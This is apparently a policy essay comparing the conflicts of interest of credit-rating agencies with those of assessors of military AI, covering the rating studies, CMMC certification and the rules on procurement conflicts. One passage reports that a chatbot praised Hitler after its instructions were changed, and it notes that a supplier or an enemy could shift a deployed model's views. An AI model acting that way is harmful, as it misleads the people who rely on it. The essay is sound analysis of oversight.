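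If two honest agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one rating step (such as from A− to A), an issuer that picks the higher rating will get one that is about 0.56 steps too high on average. With three agencies, the bias rises to 0.85 steps. If the errors are a fifth as large, the bias from choosing between two agencies falls to about 0.11 steps. The model depends on investors not correcting for this bias, which they could do by marking the rating down if they knew how many agencies the issuer had approached.

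In Bolton and colleagues' model, shopping also means that a single honest agency can serve investors better than two honest agencies, even though two opinions contain more information. The second agency gives the issuer another chance of a good rating, which it can use to overcharge the trusting investors. This result requires a fairly large share of trusting investors and an issuer who can hide bad ratings. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings.

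### What happened when S&P changed its customers

Moody's and S&P started charging issuers at different times, which created something close to an experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Until July 1974, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

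S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The rise lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 10 basis points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. A change in the economy can't easily explain the result, because it should have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P's ratings also rose only where it had the most reason to please issuers, on bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

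But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies' ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default after issuers started paying, relative to the ratings of agencies that investors paid. One plausible reason is that agencies consider private information from a company only if it pays for its rating, as Becker and Milbourn note. The fee may therefore give an agency better evidence as well as a reason to favour the company.

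Both findings could be right, because an agency with access to a company's books could become more accurate on average while still resolving doubtful cases in favour of its best customers. The comparison with Moody's is good evidence that the change of payer raised S&P's ratings, but it can't show that the old ratings were correct.

### Did competition help?

Politicians and regulators had long wanted more competition among rating agencies, on the theory that rivals keep firms honest. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than others, they could compare Moody's and S&P ratings from 1995 to 2006 between industries where Fitch had a large share of ratings and industries where it had a small one.

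The two older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with an average increase of 0.19 steps in companies' ratings, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step. After Becker and Milbourn controlled for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, the effect fell to about one company in nine and became statistically less certain. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

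The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In one calculation, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. This large loss of information is more serious than a small general rise in ratings, which an alert investor could correct for.

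Shopping is an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Defaults had not become harder to foresee either, since companies' accounts predicted them no worse where Fitch was strong. Becker and Milbourn favour an explanation based on reputation. An agency protects its reputation to preserve future profits, and a new rival reduces those profits, so competition lowers L in the condition above.

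Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no relation once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. This is a serious objection because Fitch didn't choose industries at random, and the claim that competition damaged corporate ratings is now disputed.

The effect of competition may also depend on the business. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition improved stock analysts' work. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and the forecasts are short-term, so clients soon learn who was wrong. The quality of insurance company ratings also apparently improved when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, previously the only rater.

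### The mortgage boom

The most relevant evidence comes from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), because corporate bonds didn't cause the financial crisis. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) obtained data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Of these, 373 were built from mortgage-backed and similar securities, and 393 from company loans. The data included the output of the agency's own risk model, so Griffin and Tang could compare the model's output with what the agency did.

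On average, the agency's model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of each CDO, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. The difference of 12.1 percentage points was an adjustment made outside the model. Such adjustments can be legitimate, since a model may leave out insurance or a manager's experience, but 84% of them favoured the issuer. Insurance, extra collateral and the manager's experience explained very little of the adjustments, and the best predictor was a poor result from the model. For the fifth of CDOs with the worst results, the model supported 42.6% AAA and the agency added 26.8 points, while it added almost nothing for the fifth with the best results.

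CDOs with larger adjustments had been downgraded more by July 2009, even after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the agency's staff had based the adjustments on useful information that the model left out, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007 more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only the agency's published standard for AA.

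This is the strongest evidence that agencies departed from their own rules, but it doesn't explain the whole collapse. The average adjustment was 8.1 points for CDOs of mortgage-backed and similar securities and 16.0 points for those built on company loans. Yet by July 2009 the agencies had downgraded 79% of the AAA tranches in the mortgage-related group, compared with 30% in the loan group. Since the group with the smaller adjustments was downgraded far more often, something else must have been badly wrong with the mortgage ratings.

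An obvious possible explanation is an error in the agency's model. Griffin and Tang accepted the agency's assumptions about loan quality and how likely the loans were to default together, so their comparison can't detect a mistake in those assumptions. They also built a simple simulation from the same inputs, and its results were close to the agency's, with a correlation of 0.82. The agency was therefore using a fairly standard method, but that method would still give bad answers if everyone underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices.

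Many people in the business believed the ratings. S&P's president told Congress that the company's historical data and assumptions had significantly underestimated what happened. That explanation suited S&P, but banks that arranged CDOs made the same mistake with their own money. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch each wrote off more than $25 billion on CDOs built from mortgage-backed and similar securities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in the business knew the ratings were false.

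Internal emails don't settle the question either. Griffin and Tang note that the SEC examined more than two million of them and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the most famous, from April 2007, an analyst joked that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". One joke proves little about an industry, and so does the scarcity of similar emails, because a firm can gradually become lenient without anybody writing it down.

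Optimism and incentives are hard to separate, even in principle. An agency choosing between two defensible assumptions about house prices had a commercial reason to prefer the more optimistic one, and its analysts could then apply it sincerely. The adjustments are easier to interpret because they came on top of any optimism already in the model, though a sincere optimist might have made them too.

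### Shopping or matching the competition?

If issuers were shopping for ratings, CDO tranches with a single AAA rating should have defaulted more often than those with two, because the other agency may have refused to give a good rating. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* instead found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating.

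The study's alternative to shopping is catering, in which an agency relaxes its standards to keep up with a rival. The study found that agencies adjusted ratings upwards when their competitor had made more lenient assumptions. An issuer then has no need to hide a bad rating, because the stricter agency has already raised it. However, Griffin and Tang mention earlier findings that mortgage-related CDOs with several ratings had fewer recent downgrades, which fits shopping better, though their own data showed no such advantage.

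An issuer's threat to take its business to another agency can inflate a rating even if the issuer never leaves. Forcing agencies to publish every rating would expose shopping, where an issuer seeks several ratings and discloses only the best. But if an agency catered to the issuer by raising its rating to match a competitor's AAA, publication would not reveal it, since both ratings would be AAA.

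Reputation must have restrained the agencies to some extent, or they would have rated everything AAA. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 in which concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. CDOs were a newer product with fewer and larger customers, and their boom came mostly after that period. Quite possibly, reputation was enough to restrain the agencies when they rated corporate bonds but not when they rated CDOs.

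### The reforms after 2008

New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, made the first deal with the three big agencies in June 2008. For three years, issuers of certain structured products would pay the agencies upfront, before the initial analysis, instead of paying only for a rating they liked. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, because the fee no longer depends on the rating. An issuer can still pay for several ratings and publish the best, so Bolton and colleagues would combine upfront fees with compulsory disclosure of every rating an issuer requests.

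Bolton and colleagues also identify a problem with paying an assessor regardless of the result. If careful work is expensive and the client can't see how much of it the agency did, an agency that has already been paid will do as little as possible. In the model, its rating ends up no better than a coin toss, even though the agency is completely neutral. They therefore want a regulator to check the agencies' methods as well.

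Congress gave the SEC oversight of rating agencies in 2006 and strengthened it in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis. The SEC barred agencies from advising on products they rate and made them disclose their track records, which should raise q by making bad ratings easier to notice. It left them free to sell other services. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that Moody's earned $1.2 billion from its analytics business in 2015, on top of $2.3 billion from ratings. A client can reward an agency for a favourable rating by buying its data, even if the rating fee is fixed.

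The boldest proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate approved a plan by Senator Al Franken for a board to assign each new structured product to one of the recognised agencies. The final act asked the SEC to study the idea instead, and the board was never created. The act also required GAO to review other ways of paying the agencies, and GAO did so in 2012.

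Central assignment would address both problems. A lenient agency wouldn't win more work by being lenient, so B would fall to nearly nothing, and an issuer couldn't keep asking agencies until one gave it the rating it wanted. But like upfront fees, a guaranteed share of the work would give an agency little reason to work hard. The board could send more business to the agencies with the best records, but with long-dated bonds it might take a decade to find out which those were. The closest real trial of the idea involved pollution auditors.

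If investors paid for ratings again, their interests could also bias the ratings. Becker and Milbourn observe that someone who already owns a bond may prefer not to see it downgraded, especially if accounting rules would then force them to report a loss. Investors who don't pay could also still copy the ratings, more easily now than when they needed a photocopier.

White suggested reducing the demand for ratings instead. Regulators would stop relying on the agencies, and a bank would have to justify the safety of its bonds to its own supervisor. Bad ratings would then do less harm, and new firms with different methods could compete. Dodd-Frank told federal agencies to remove ratings from many of their rules, but regulators found it hard to stop using them. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that when the Federal Reserve set up a programme to buy company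 bonds early in the Covid pandemic, its rules still referred to ratings from the major agencies. Before the pandemic, two SEC advisory committees had again been examining how the agencies make their money.

In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) concludes that the rules introduced between 2006 and 2010 did not make ratings more accurate, and that one of them made ratings shopping worse. He accepts that there is ample evidence of shopping and of agencies inflating ratings to win business, but he thinks the agencies' larger problem is weak analysis. In his view, banning issuer payment would not fix that, although income from investors might give agencies a reason to improve their analysis. Nobody can yet test that claim under central assignment, because no agency has ever worked under it.

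## Whether the credit-rating conflict recurs in military AI

A ministry usually pays for the assessment of an AI system and often picks the assessor, which partly achieves the arrangement that credit-rating reformers sought but never got. It is unclear whether this keeps verdicts honest, because no published study appears to have measured how often assessors of military AI give lenient ones. The next best approach is to check which of the conditions that distorted credit ratings also exist in military procurement.

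### The conditions compared

| Condition | Credit ratings | Military AI | How military AI compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The issuer | Mostly a central office of the ministry | Better |
| Who chooses the assessor | The issuer | The ministry, sometimes through the office that wants the system | Better, but less so when that office chooses |
| Whether the vendor can shop | Yes, and it can hide refusals | Not in a shared test, but possibly for evidence it supplies itself | Better in shared tests |
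| Whether a pass unlocks a sale | Often, because of regulation | Often, but the buyer can waive its own rule | Mixed |
| How soon failures show | Often after years | Quickly if someone counts the targets, otherwise perhaps never | Mixed |
| Whether anyone can trace them to the assessor | With difficulty | With greater difficulty | Worse |
| Whether rival opinions are public | Usually, once issued | Rarely | Worse |

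The clearest improvement over credit rating is in who pays, since the known contracts were funded mostly from central budgets. These contracts are a small sample from a secretive market, and a vendor may be paying an assessor somewhere without outsiders knowing. A ministry also has a better reason than a bond issuer to want an accurate assessment. An issuer with an inflated rating keeps the money from the bond sale while investors take the loss, but a ministry that pays for a lenient assessment is left with any faults in the drone it buys.

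The ministry's advantage shrinks when the programme office chooses the assessor, because the office wants the system even though it isn't selling anything. Britain's JSP 936 doesn't rule out this arrangement.

Suppliers cannot easily shop for a favourable assessment in the Arena, because they all take the same tests from the same assessor. Shopping is easier when a supplier produces its own evidence, since it could commission three private assessments and submit only the most favourable. The supplier would probably gain more from this than a bond issuer would, because competent assessors are more likely to disagree about a drone than about a simple bond.

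A pass matters a lot to the vendor, because a vendor whose model is eliminated in the first round of a competition earns nothing from it, whereas a bond that misses investment grade can still sell at a lower price. However, the ministry wrote the assessment requirement and can waive it. An American bank couldn't waive the regulator's ban on speculative bonds, so bond issuers needed an agency's rating to sell to it. If a programme office in a hurry can get permission to skip the assessment, it doesn't need a lenient assessor.

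Failures in a military AI system can show up much sooner than a default on a ten-year bond, if someone records them. Suppose an assessor certifies that a drone finds 86% of vehicles on snow when it really finds 62%. If an army parks 30 trucks in the snow and flies the drone over them, the drone should miss about 11. If each truck were an independent trial, a drone that really found 86% would miss at least 11 only about once in 600 exercises, so a single winter exercise could discredit the certification. In combat, though, the army has no list of enemy trucks to check against, and the drone's records don't show the ones it missed. Bad advice from a planning agent may be even harder to spot, because nobody sees how the other plan would have turned out.

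Tracing a failure back to the assessor is harder still. The vendor may have retrained the model since the test, or the army may have fitted another camera. The assessor can also blame an enemy who was trying to make the system fail, an excuse that rating agencies didn't have, though they could blame a recession.

The public can usually compare Moody's and S&P's ratings of a bond, but military test results mostly stay inside the ministry. This secrecy also limits research, because economists who looked for bias in credit ratings needed both the ratings and the later defaults. Nobody outside government can do the same for military AI, so the lack of proof that assurance firms are lenient is not very reassuring.

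An assessor of military AI therefore seems to have less to gain from leniency (B) than a rating agency did, and less chance of getting caught (q). Because both are lower, the condition B > q × L may or may not hold.

### CMMC, where the contractor does pay

The closest thing in defence to an issuer-paid rating is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), an American scheme in which private firms certify how well contractors protect sensitive government data. It covers the security of a contractor's computers, not the quality of its AI, but the contractor chooses and pays the assessor and needs its approval to win certain work.

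Congress ordered a common security framework for contractors in December 2019, and the Pentagon settled on three levels in 2021. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) describes the levels. At Level 1, contractors check themselves against 15 basic requirements every year. Level 2 has 110 requirements and applies to companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Some may assess themselves, but those with information critical to national security must hire an authorised assessor. Level 3, for the highest-priority programmes, adds 24 requirements and an inspection by government assessors.

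Most companies at Level 2 would need a paid third-party assessment. The department expected about 35% of its contractors to require one and only 2% to need just a Level 2 self-assessment, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Companies must repeat the third-party assessment every three years.

The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that authorises the assessors, describes how a contractor gets certified. The contractor finds an assessment firm on an online marketplace and hires it under a private contract, without asking the government. The firm must assign at least three certified assessors, who check the contractor against the 320 detailed objectives that make up the 110 requirements. The contractor must meet every requirement for a full pass. The firm then uploads the results to a Pentagon database.

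PreVeil, which sells security software to these contractors, puts the assessor's fee at $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized company. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that the whole certification process can cost a small company as much as $593,800. If both figures are right, the fee is only 5% to 8% of that maximum, and the rest presumably goes on computers, software and paperwork. A company that has spent half a million dollars preparing will badly want to pass, and a second assessment would add comparatively little to its costs.

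The scheme has rules against the obvious abuses. An assessment firm must pass a background check and a review of foreign ownership, sign a code of professional conduct and run an approved appeals process. A certified quality control lead must monitor how each team works. The programme's regulation, 32 CFR part 170, also bars assessors from certifying a contractor they helped prepare for assessment within the previous three years.

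The Cyber AB enforces the code of conduct, but the Pentagon engaged it under a no-cost contract, and firms that want to become assessors must pay application and activation fees. The Cyber AB therefore presumably depends on money from the firms it polices, which is a smaller version of the conflict it is supposed to control.

Other features make CMMC less vulnerable to this conflict than the ratings of mortgage products were. A fixed checklist leaves less to the assessor's judgement than a robustness test does. Assessment firms also have many small clients. The Cyber AB counts about 2,000 certified contractors since early 2025 and more than 110 assessment firms, or about 18 certificates per firm, so losing one client would hurt a firm but not ruin it. The agencies that rated CDOs depended on far fewer clients.

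Assessors have also been scarce, which should make it easier for them to be strict, because an assessor with a queue of clients can fail one and move on to the next. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports experts' view that the department needs thousands of assessors, not around 100, to shorten waits and lower fees. If thousands were competing for work, contractors would pay less but could more easily threaten to switch assessors. Becker and Milbourn's disputed finding about Fitch suggests that this could weaken standards, though that risk would be a poor reason to keep small companies waiting for months.

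Contractors might still shop around in private by buying mock assessments. The Cyber AB bought one before its own official assessment and found it extremely useful. Most companies would use a mock assessment to find and close gaps, which is the point of the scheme. But a contractor could also use several to find out which firm was easiest to satisfy, before any official result reached the Pentagon's database. There is no evidence of contractors doing this.

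### What the inspector general found

The inspector general concluded in January 2025 that the Pentagon had not ensured an effective process for authorising assessors. The auditors examined 11 of the 48 assessment firms that ExecutiveGov reports were authorised in September 2023. All 11 had met ten of the twelve entry requirements. But the Cyber AB had authorised two of them without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct, and four without checking that the quality control lead held the right certificate. It had not adequately checked that any of the 11 had the required specialists on staff or under contract.

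The DoD Inspector General's auditors traced the problem to the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, which had no process for checking the Cyber AB's decisions. One of their ten recommendations was to verify the key staff at every authorised firm within 30 days and have the Cyber AB revoke authorisations where necessary. That recommendation was one of five still unresolved when the report came out, meaning the department had either not agreed to it or not offered a remedy the auditors accepted.

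The audit is good evidence of weak oversight, but it doesn't show that any assessor passed a contractor who should have failed. The auditors studied how firms got into the scheme, not how they judged their clients. They could hardly have studied those judgements, because the scheme took effect in December 2024 and the 2,000 certificates came afterwards. At least 60 of today's firms also gained their authorisation after September 2023. Whether a firm's paperwork is complete doesn't establish how strictly it assesses contractors.

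### The suspension of CMMC

The second phase of the rollout, due to begin on 10 November 2026, would have made third-party certification a condition of many contracts. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended that phase and set up a task force to review the whole scheme. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors for driving small businesses away from military work, according to MeriTalk. Industry executives had given the same warning (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). The DoD CIO's page ties the review to Hegseth's drive to get equipment to troops faster.

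The underlying security requirements still apply. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the department will enforce them in the meantime through self-assessments and selected inspections by government staff. It received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said over half supported a pause and some reform. When the review began, McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) noted that the task force's final report was due in mid-September. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. That appears to be the latest public development, and there was no sign by early December that the third-party requirement had returned.

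The suspension removes the conflict over payment by removing the assessor, but the contractor now judges itself, which is a worse conflict. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment has already failed in defence. It has an interest in saying so, but it also admits that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the mock assessment and the government inspection that followed. It explains that security staff who report a gap may look to their bosses as though they haven't been doing their jobs. That is plausible, and the Cyber AB has little reason to invent an embarrassing story about itself.

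In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, also opposes loosening the standard now. Davies replies to this sort of criticism that "compliance doesn't equal security", because a certificate describes one moment while attackers keep changing their methods. She also complains that CMMC ignored the machinery on factory floors. These are reasonable criticisms of what the assessors check, but they don't explain why a contractor would check it better alone. Davies accepts that the department still has to work out how suppliers will prove they follow the rules.

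Under CMMC, a contractor that makes a significant change to a certified network must pay for a complete new assessment, and the Cyber AB thinks this discourages companies from improving their security. AI vendors may retrain their models much more often than a manufacturer rebuilds its network, so if a similar certificate for AI required them to buy a full assessment each time, some would leave known faults alone. The Cyber AB would let assessors check only what had changed, but that is riskier for a learned system, because retraining can also damage behaviour it was not meant to change.

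### The office that wants the system

A programme office has reason to press for certification whoever pays the assessor. If its drone fails the assessment, the office has to explain a delay, and possibly a cancelled programme, even though it had no profit at stake. Its position resembles that of an investor who already owns a bond and doesn't want it downgraded. The office may be able to influence the operating conditions, the pass mark or the choice of assessor.

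There is no documented case of a programme office pressuring a commercial AI assessor for a lenient verdict. Most complaints concern assessments that the buyer appears to have skipped or rushed. In July 2025 the CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for military work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than was spent on these four contracts.

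Khlaaf argued that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that public evaluation results suggested the companies' models would fall short of normal defence thresholds. Khlaaf also noted that xAI's Grok chatbot had recently praised Hitler after the company changed its instructions. Khlaaf took this to show that a supplier, or an enemy who gained access to its systems, could push a model towards a particular view after the military had come to rely on it. A test before purchase would not detect such a change, so the example supports continued monitoring.

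The CDAO argues that the military has to use these models to learn what they are good for. It said the contracts would give the department more experience with frontier AI, teach the companies about military needs and help it "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". It also presented the awards as proof that the department could buy as fast as the technology was moving. Models do improve quickly, and by the time a two-year assessment is finished, the vendor may no longer sell the model that was assessed.

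Speed is a much better argument for letting staff try a model on office work than for letting the model help choose targets. Khlaaf accepts that experiments and research may not need full testing, but notes that the CDAO announced these contracts as addressing "critical national security challenges". The contracts paid for development, so more testing could have followed before anyone relied on the results. The CDAO had also hired Scale the year before to design tests of language models. But the CDAO's announcement of the contracts doesn't mention any independent assessment, and the Pentagon's later manual on testing AI left out generative models. Khlaaf's complaint therefore looks fair as a description of the public record, though that record can't establish what the CDAO did in private.

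The CDAO isn't a neutral buyer either, since its stated mission is to accelerate the adoption of AI. Britain seems to have a similar problem. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest post on the website of the trade body techUK, counts more than 400 AI initiatives at the Ministry of Defence. It cites Alan Turing Institute research which found that assurance still has a reputation for slowing things down.

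The same post discusses a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of the four companies. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and said current systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government disagreed, refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The post calls this an assurance failure because neither side could point to an independent evaluation that both trusted. This explanation is only partly convincing. A good test could have measured the model's error rate in a particular job, but the two sides would still have disagreed about what rate was acceptable and whether a supplier may limit how a government uses its product.

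In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

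### Assessors with something else to sell

Rating agencies sold data and analysis alongside their ratings, but they didn't issue mortgage bonds. Some AI assessors do sell AI. Scale, for example, sells it to the department whose tests it designed. In this respect, the conflict of interest is worse in military AI than it was in credit ratings.

The bias could also make a tester too harsh. A company that tests language models and also sells systems built on them has a reason to be lenient with its own and its partners' products and hard on everybody else's. Unfair failures harm rivals, and also the army if it ends up with the second-best model. They are also difficult to distinguish from rigour, because a company that fails most of what it tests looks strict.

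A consultancy in Deloitte's position might hope to win the Defence AI Centre's next contract, and could reasonably suspect that a run of negative reports would hurt its chances. That could give it a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks for a favourable verdict. The incentive is stronger when the firm's other work for the client is worth more. An assessor that earns £100,000 from testing and £5 million from advice has much more to lose by annoying the client than one that only tests. The public contract notices don't give enough detail to calculate the ratio of advisory to testing income for any of the firms.

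Companies that sell repairs have an incentive to find faults, including trivial ones that their own products fix. This bias could waste money, but it is safer than leniency when the system being assessed is a weapon. The buyer can limit the bias by having someone else confirm the faults before paying for repairs.

CMMC assessors face fewer of these temptations. Most are small businesses, and the Cyber AB notes that they don't hold contracts with the department. The AI market is still too small and specialised for a ministry to insist on the same separation everywhere. People who know how to build a model are often the best at breaking it, and a rule that barred every firm with an AI product would exclude much of the available talent.

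### What might keep assessors strict

Assessors of military AI have reasons to be careful that rating agencies lacked, most importantly that they have so few customers. A rating agency that misled investors could still collect fees from thousands of issuers, but a small British firm that lost the Ministry of Defence's trust might have no other military customer. Repeat business strengthens the incentive to be careful, because a ministry that expects to buy assessments for years can compare each one with how the system performs in service and stop hiring a firm that is repeatedly wrong.

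That works only if the people who award the next contract want to hear about failures. If they would rather have a quick pass, dependence on a single customer makes the assessor more compliant. White thought that having many customers kept bond ratings fairly honest, and a firm that depends on one ministry lacks that protection. The discipline is probably strongest where an office with no stake in the programme decides whom to hire again.

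Security vetting is a weaker safeguard. Certified CMMC assessors undergo a government background investigation that takes several months, and someone who has waited that long has a reason not to risk the job. But the investigation checks whether a person can be trusted with sensitive information, and someone who passes may still be a lenient assessor. The Cyber AB wants to use commercial background checks instead, to relieve the shortage of assessors. This change would probably make little difference to their verdicts. Secrecy may even protect poor assessors, because colleagues who notice a bad assessment can't discuss it in public.

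Legal liability could deter outright fraud. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can sue companies that knowingly make false claims for public money, including contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. An AI assessor that billed the Pentagon for tests it never ran would face a similar risk. But an assessor can be lenient without lying, for example by reporting a bad result only in an annex. The Cyber AB also thinks the threat of prosecution failed to make contractors' self-assessments honest, although it offers no figures.

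None of these arguments can replace measuring how often firms wrongly certify contractors, which CMMC could do fairly cheaply. Government assessors could re-examine a random sample of recent certificates before the contractors' networks had changed much. If they checked 59 and would have passed every one, they could rule out a wrongful pass rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If they found several bad certificates, they could check whether these came mostly from firms with the most competition or the most to lose from an unhappy client, which would help distinguish a conflict of interest from incompetence.

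A ministry could run the same check on AI by having a second assessor evaluate the model without seeing the first assessor's verdict. It would need to have kept the exact version of the model, the test images and the original pass mark.

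## What procurement law says about conflicts and reporting failures

A ministry that re-tests certified systems catches a lenient assessor only after it has certified them. To catch the problem earlier, procurement law requires the buyer to check, before signing a contract, whether the firm has other business that could bias its work. Under American rules, a contractor has an organisational conflict of interest when its other activities or relationships could make its advice less than impartial or give it an unfair advantage over competitors.

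The US rules on organizational conflicts of interest are in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases. *President Biden Signs New Legislation to Identify and Mitigate Organizational Conflicts* (2023), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the subpart as a set of general rules, so lawyers also rely heavily on past cases. The usual division of these conflicts into three types comes from a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from losing bidders.

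### Three kinds of conflict

A firm has impaired objectivity when its verdict under one contract could affect its income from another source. If the Pentagon hires a company to test five language models, and the company owns shares in the maker of one of them, it has a reason to rate that model generously and the other four harshly. Subpart 9.5 covers both risks by barring a contractor from evaluating its own offers or a competitor's without proper safeguards.

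Biased ground rules arise when a firm helps write the specification or the test and then competes under it. A company whose drone model works well at night might design a test with many night images. It may do so without intending to cheat, because people who have spent years on night vision tend to think it matters.

The third type, unequal access to information, is almost unavoidable for an assessor. To tune an attack to a vendor's model, the assessor may need the model's internal parameters, and in testing the model it learns how the model works and where it fails. If the assessor later sells a competing model, it will have seen a rival's trade secrets through work the government paid for.

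| Type | AI assessor's position | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired objectivity | Tests a model made by a company it partly owns | Give that test to an unconnected firm |
| Biased ground rules | Designs a test, then enters its own model | Bar the firm from that competition |
| Unequal access to information | Inspects rivals' models, then sells a competing one | Separate the staff and bind them to confidentiality |

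A firewall, which separates the staff of two teams, can stop confidential information from passing between them. It does very little about impaired objectivity, because the company profits from a favourable verdict whichever team writes it. GAO has made this point repeatedly, which is a problem for large consultancies that propose firewalls for every kind of conflict.

### What the contracting officer must do

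The contracting officer is the official with legal authority to commit the government to a contract. Under the long-standing text of subpart 9.5, that officer must look for potential conflicts as early in the purchase as possible, judge how serious they are, and avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before awarding the contract.

A consultancy might bid to assess planning software while also earning $5 million a year advising the software's maker. The officer could avoid the conflict by choosing another bidder, or might mitigate it by having an unconnected subcontractor do the testing and report directly to the government. Before rejecting the consultancy because of the conflict, the officer must give it the reasons and a chance to reply.

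The officer can also ask for a waiver. The head of the agency, or a senior official with delegated authority, may grant one by deciding in writing that applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. A waiver can be reasonable if, for example, only two companies in the country can attack a certain kind of model and both also sell models, since a conflicted assessment may be better than none. But a department in a hurry could make the same argument about almost any assessor.

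Enforcement relies largely on disappointed competitors, who, unlike the soldiers who will use the system, can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. They need hard facts rather than suspicion, and both bodies tend to defer to a contracting officer's properly documented judgement. This works tolerably well when rivals know each other's business, but badly when an assessor has private investors or undisclosed clients, and not at all if nobody else bid.

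### The 2022 statute and the rewritten rules

Congress tried to make these general rules more specific. The *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act* (2022) required the FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the regulation, to define the three types of conflict and give examples. It also required the council to write standard clauses that make contractors disclose relevant information and limit the future work they can take. One required example was a consultant whose employees work simultaneously for a regulatory agency and a company it regulates. An assessor could easily be in that position if the same engineers tested a model for the Pentagon and advised its vendor.

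The act also directed the council to let contracting officers consider professional standards that bind a contractor. This could eventually help a specialist AI tester, which might cite its accreditation as evidence that it manages conflicts properly.

The deadline was 27 June 2024, 18 months after the signing. The Department of Defense and two civilian agencies proposed a rule on 15 January 2025 (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2025), more than six months late. An executive order that spring then required a much larger project, a rewrite of the whole FAR. The order gave officials until 13 October 2025, according to *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, a law firm's guide. The FAR Council issued model text one part at a time, and agencies adopted it through "class deviations", which let them depart from the official FAR before it is formally amended.

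The rewrite left out the conflict rule. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* notes that the new text did not implement the January 2025 proposal, which would have defined the three types of conflict. The Commerce Department (2025), whose version took effect on 15 January 2026, told its staff that "subsequent policy" would address the matter. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that the council left the rule to a separate rulemaking. No final rule appears to have followed, almost four years after Congress asked for one.

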